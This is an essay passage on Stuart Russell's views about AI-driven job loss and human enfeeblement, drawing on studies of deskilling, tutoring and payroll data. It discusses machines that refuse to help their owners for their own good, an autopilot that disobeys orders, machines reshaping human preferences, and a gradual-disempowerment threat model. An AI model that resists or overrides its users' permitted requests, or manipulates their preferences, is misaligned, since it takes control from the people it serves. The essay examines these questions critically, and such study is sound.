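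People should be most likely to prefer humans in care and therapy, but the evidence is mixed. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies written by AI. Some participants were told that a human had written the replies, and they found them more empathic and supportive. People looking for emotional engagement also consistently chose a human over AI. The preference seems real, but it depends on what people are told, so a company could exploit it by passing off a machine as a person. One of Russell's proposed "red lines" would forbid AI systems to pose as human, which would protect clients and the livelihoods of human carers.

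Customers may accept a good enough machine even when they know it is a machine. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues gave a therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Over four weeks, the chatbot users' symptoms improved more than those of the other half, who were on a waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients in other studies rate their bond with a therapist. Staff monitored the conversations, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, but for many people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is also a waiting list.

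### Who would pay

Even if people strongly prefer to be served by humans, they can use only so much of one another's time. If half the population worked thirty hours a week in one-to-one services, the average person, babies included, would have to receive fifteen hours of such services a week. That is far more coaching than most adults would accept. Fifteen hours is more plausible if it includes care for small children, the sick and the very old, which families now mostly provide without pay. Paying them for it would officially create jobs but give no one anything new to do. Classes and concerts need fewer workers for each hour that a customer receives, so they make full employment harder to reach.

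The customers also need an income. A tutor and a therapist can pay each other, but neither can buy food or electricity from a fully automated company unless its owners want lessons or therapy, or a government passes on some of the profits. Russell noted after the Reith Lectures that executive coaches earn well because they serve rich people and corporations. In 2026 he told Handelsblatt that shareholders would eventually demand that AI replace chief executives, which would leave the coaches without many of their clients.

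An economy of interpersonal services therefore needs redistribution, or widely shared ownership of the machines, almost as much as a world without jobs does. If world output rose tenfold, as in Russell's estimate, a tenth of it would be enough to pay everyone on Earth 10,000 dollars a year. Collecting that money would be difficult, because the machines' owners may live in one or two countries and most of the people who need the payments in others. One of the Forum's scenarios suggests a global tax regime.

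Governments could also keep some jobs for people by law. Russell raised this with Handelsblatt, joking that politicians would protect their own profession first. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Many people would want a human judge for moral reasons, however good the alternative. But there are few judges and politicians, and a country that required human managers or lawyers throughout its economy would have higher costs than one that did not. Russell expects companies to replace their chief executives with AI because their competitors have done so.

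### Payrolls in 2025 and 2026

Employment data offer an early check on how AI affects hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared employment by age and by occupations' exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

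The researchers compared occupations within the same firm to rule out general trouble at particular companies. This accounts for a firm that cuts jobs in every occupation, but less well for one that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic and then stopped. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which makes AI a more likely cause. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson still saw no economy-wide destruction of jobs. The two findings are compatible, since young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce and some will have found other work.

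Russell would expect something similar at this stage. He told Handelsblatt that the effect of AI on jobs depends heavily on the industry, and that the Swedish payments company Klarna had replaced customer service staff with AI, only to rehire people six months later because it did not work. On his account, employment can hold up as long as displaced workers can move to tasks that machines do badly. An optimist who thinks new jobs will always appear also expects high employment now, so today's figures are consistent with both views. High employment now does not rule out a later fall, just as the number of horses in America was still high in 1900, before machines replaced them.

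What happens to people after they lose their jobs would be more telling evidence. Russell's case gets weaker if they keep finding work at similar pay, even as AI takes over the occupations they move into. It gets stronger if their pay falls towards the cost of running a machine, or if wages for care and teaching stay low while demand for that work grows.

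## Enfeeblement and lost autonomy, 2016 to 2026

If machines do most of the work, people lose a practical reason to learn how to do it themselves. Russell fears that this will lead to what he calls enfeeblement, a gradual loss of knowledge, skill and drive that would leave people unable to run their own lives. He illustrates the danger with a short story and an animated film.

### Forster's Machine and the ship in *WALL-E*

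In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people live alone in underground rooms where a vast Machine supplies their food, air and company. They talk by video and listen to one another's lectures. They understand less and less about how the Machine works, and engineering gives way to ritual. When the Machine begins to fail, nobody can mend it, and the people who depend on it die. Russell discussed the story in a podcast interview as early as November 2016. In *Human Compatible*, he admires how much Forster foresaw, from the internet to a dislike of meeting in person, and quotes the hero, Kuno, who sees what is happening but cannot stop it.

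Russell compares the future he fears to a cruise that goes on forever, "exactly as envisaged" in the 2008 film *WALL-E*. In the film, humanity has spent 700 years on a luxury spaceship after abandoning a polluted Earth. The ship still works and robots do everything, but the passengers are helpless. They lie in floating chairs, too fat and weak to walk.

But the film's cruise ends when the captain becomes curious about Earth, learns about it from the ship's computer and overpowers an autopilot that has orders never to go back. His curiosity has survived seven centuries of human idleness, which makes the film more hopeful than Russell's use of it. The autopilot's disobedience is also irrelevant to Russell's argument, which applies even to machines that always obey.

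### A trillion years of learning

More than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, and Russell estimates that they have spent about a trillion person-years, or an average of ten years each, learning and teaching so that civilization could continue. They had no alternative, because knowledge could survive only if new people learned it. A medical book can preserve a treatment for centuries, but someone has to read it before it helps a patient. Machines can both store knowledge and apply it, so civilization could continue without anyone who understands that knowledge.

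Russell writes that a trillion years of learning would then, in a real sense, be lost, and that the process would be very hard to reverse. The trillion figure overstates the difficulty, because most of those years went into teaching each generation what the last one already knew. Giving eight billion people fifteen years of education each would take 120 billion person-years, about an eighth of the total, and the machines could do the teaching. A generation that wanted the knowledge back could probably recover much of it within a few decades. It would fail if the machines broke down first, as Forster's machine does, and there is also a danger that no generation would want to try.

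### Why each person might stop learning

Russell calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share because each of them gains by doing so. Years of hard study may seem pointless to someone whose machine already has the skill, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. In a town of 1,000 people, training as an engineer takes each person 100 points of effort. Every engineer makes the town a little better at understanding and correcting its machines, which is worth one point to each resident. Today engineering also brings a higher salary, worth 150 points, so a person who trains ends up 51 points better off. If machines take the engineering jobs, the salary disappears and the same person ends up 99 points worse off by training. Nobody trains, although each resident would be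 900 points better off if everyone did.

The example assumes that every extra engineer helps as much as the last. If the town needs only twenty engineers, pride or a modest grant might be enough to keep them. Civilization would then be safer, but everyone else would depend on those twenty engineers as well as on the machines. That would not satisfy Russell. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* (2020), he described the danger as a future in which "the vast majority of individuals" have little autonomy, awareness or knowledge, and he ranked it as a disaster alongside nuclear war and the destruction of the habitable world.

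The machines in this scenario always obey people. Solving the control problem would therefore not prevent enfeeblement, and might speed it up, because people will hand over more of their lives to machines they can trust.

### Machines that hold back

Russell's model of safe AI, the assistance game, gives a machine the single aim of satisfying human preferences but leaves it uncertain what they are, so it has to learn them from what people do and say. Russell argues that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, because people do not want to become helpless. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), that machines would know people don't want a future of "idle enfeeblement" and would at some point have to stop tying people's shoelaces.

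Parents do the same for a child, but Russell admits that the comparison is flawed. Humans are supposed to be in charge of machines, whereas children, as he points out in *Human Compatible*, cannot switch their parents off. A machine in an assistance game lets people overrule it, and this is much of what makes it safe. If its owner insists on help with the laces, it can either tie them or resist, and a machine that resists its owner for the owner's own good is hard to distinguish from one that has taken control. People could partly solve this by binding themselves in advance, like gamblers who ask a casino to turn them away. A student could tell a machine in September to refuse to write any essays before June. But the student would have to want this in September, and every available machine would have to enforce such commitments.

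In his 2022 essay, Russell also warned that because exertion is tiring, people may deliberately build machines that give a little less weight to humanity's long-term vigour and are a little more helpful. He called this a very slippery slope. Competition adds to the risk, because a company whose assistant won't do homework will lose customers to one whose assistant will.

The machine also has to infer what people want from behaviour that often misrepresents it. Russell notes that if a machine assumed people never make mistakes and watched someone lose at chess, it would conclude that the player wanted to lose. It could similarly conclude that someone who spends every evening on the sofa wants to be weak. Russell proposes building in an account of how people actually make decisions, including their short-sightedness.

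Even perfect knowledge of one person's wishes would not be enough, because each resident of the town above loses by training. A personal assistant that served only its owner would correctly advise against it. The machines would have to serve everyone together, and Russell counts how a machine should weigh many people's interests among the unsolved problems. His essay also mentions a mathematical result that a machine with no information about human preferences will still tend to take "empowering" actions, which increase the number of things a person can do. Such actions can still weaken people, as when a lift lets them reach more floors but their legs get weaker.

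Preferences also change, and Russell doesn't know whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. A child who grows up with machines that do everything may sincerely prefer life that way. Russell also worries that machines could gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and people who want little and can do little would be very easy to satisfy.

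### A modern Sparta

Russell therefore thinks the solution is cultural rather than technical. In *Human Compatible*, he calls for a movement to make people value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence, and compares it to a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. In the town example, the neighbours' admiration would have to replace the lost salary and be worth at least 99 points to each engineer.

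Russell could have drawn more from his comparison with Sparta. Spartan citizens stayed disciplined without having to work for a living, because they lived off the labour of the helots, a much larger population they held in bondage. But they trained as soldiers partly because they feared a helot revolt, so their discipline had a practical purpose of the kind Russell expects AI to take away.

He concedes that such a movement would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, which he had said a few pages earlier calls for "extreme caution". In his later essay he gives a good reason for caution, which is that culture and propaganda already mould people's preferences to suit those in power. A government able to make its citizens energetic could also make them obedient. Russell suggests that superintelligent machines might help to design the change and strike the right balance for each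 person, but the remedy would then depend on machines too. He told 80,000 Hours, "I don't have a solution for the enfeeblement problem".

Some professions have managed with much less drastic measures. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after it found that errors in manual flying had increased. Such measures can protect a skill as long as somebody still thinks it matters. They also depend on employers to train staff, so they would be of little use for skills that no one is paid to have.

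### Writing, chess and curiosity

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful by leading them to rely on external marks. He was partly right, since few people now memorise long poems, but writing allowed civilization to accumulate far more knowledge than anyone could remember. Russell's point about paper is a good answer to the objection that AI is no different, because writing stores knowledge but still needs a reader who understands it. A calculator is a harder case because it does the sum by itself, but somebody must still know which sum to do and notice when the answer makes no sense, and general-purpose AI could do both.

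Chess and Go suggest that people will keep practising skills that machines have mastered, and may even improve. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that they made better decisions after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading player in 2016. But people play Go for pleasure and for an audience, and it is harder to imagine enough people volunteering to spend years learning to maintain a sewage system that machines already maintain.

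Robert Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, argued that curiosity would be enough, since people already learn many things that are useless in their jobs and AI could make learning far more entertaining. Russell replied that children who grow up in the wild without human company don't write poetry or try to learn physics. In his view, scientific curiosity is the product of thousands of years of culture. People reward learning with grades, praise and Nobel prizes because society has needed it, and he thinks these customs might decay "very rapidly" once the need is gone.

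Feral children are weak evidence for this. They miss out on language and affection as well as school, whereas children in a world with AI would have families, books and excellent tutors. Members of leisured classes are a closer comparison. Charles Darwin lived on family money and studied barnacles for eight years, but many people with similar incomes spent their time on pursuits such as fox hunting. Darwin's society also still needed science and admired those who did it, so his example doesn't show whether people would still admire such work if it were no longer needed. If people are extremely adaptable, as Russell claims, culture can teach them to despise idleness as well as to accept it.

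A more radical objection is that dependence might not be so bad. Russell told 80,000 Hours about Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a civilization and humans may have no real power. He said this "might be fine" if people could trust the machines completely. His horror at Forster's world therefore seems to come more from its lack of purpose than from its being run by a machine.

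### Doctors, pupils and programmers

Several recent studies have measured how using AI affects people's skills. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

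The doctors were experienced and had good reason to stay alert, since their patients' lives could depend on it. If AI did weaken their skills, the loss of a practical motive cannot be the only cause of enfeeblement. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The clinics also did almost twice as many examinations in the later period, so tired doctors or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

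*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence about learning, from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school over four mathematics sessions. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems correctly than pupils with only their books and notes, but did 17 percent worse in an exam without the chatbot. Another group used a chatbot that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help. They did 127 percent better than the book group in practice and about as well in the exam. Holding back, as Russell wants machines to do, prevented the harm in this case but did not improve the pupils' exam results.

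The pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less. This is a problem for Russell's remedies, because people who don't notice what they are losing are unlikely to ask a machine to hold back or to join a movement for self-reliance.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who simply had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the keener learners may have asked more questions.

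AI can also strengthen people. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They had chosen to study physics and had exams to pass, so the result is better evidence of how well AI can teach than of whether people will still want to learn.

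Each of these studies covers one skill over a few hours or months. Societies regularly lose individual skills without harm, as when most people stopped learning to shoe horses. Losing the ability to run a civilization would mean losing thousands of skills at once, with too few experts left to teach them and no time to recover if the machines failed. The studies make the first step of Russell's argument more believable, at least where people let AI do the thinking, but a drop in quiz scores is far less severe than the dependence on the Machine that Forster imagined.

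### People whom nobody needs

People could keep all their skills and still lose control of their civilization. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought to function. AI could remove that need. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. The companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Organisations that insist on using humans would lose to those that don't, so all this could happen without any machine rebelling or seeking power.

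David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries gained stronger armies and richer economies by schooling their people and giving them a say in politics. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Citizens who contributed nothing to the economy could only campaign for a larger share of what the machines produce.

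In Russell's argument, people no longer know how to run things, while in Duvenaud's they may know how but have no means of making anyone listen. A Spartan love of self-reliance would not give bargaining power to a skilled engineer whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and his co-authors propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and encouraging norms that favour human influence, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Human oversight depends on people who understand what they are overseeing, so it would fail if Russell is right about enfeeblement.

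Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that states look after only the people they need. Most no longer work, but governments spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Norway has also treated its citizens well, even though its large oil income makes it less reliant on their work. But both cases depend on institutions that developed while states needed workers, and it is uncertain how long those institutions would last if that need disappeared everywhere.

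States also pay for mass schooling partly because they need skilled workers and soldiers. If that need disappears, children could lose their schooling as well as the financial incentive to learn.
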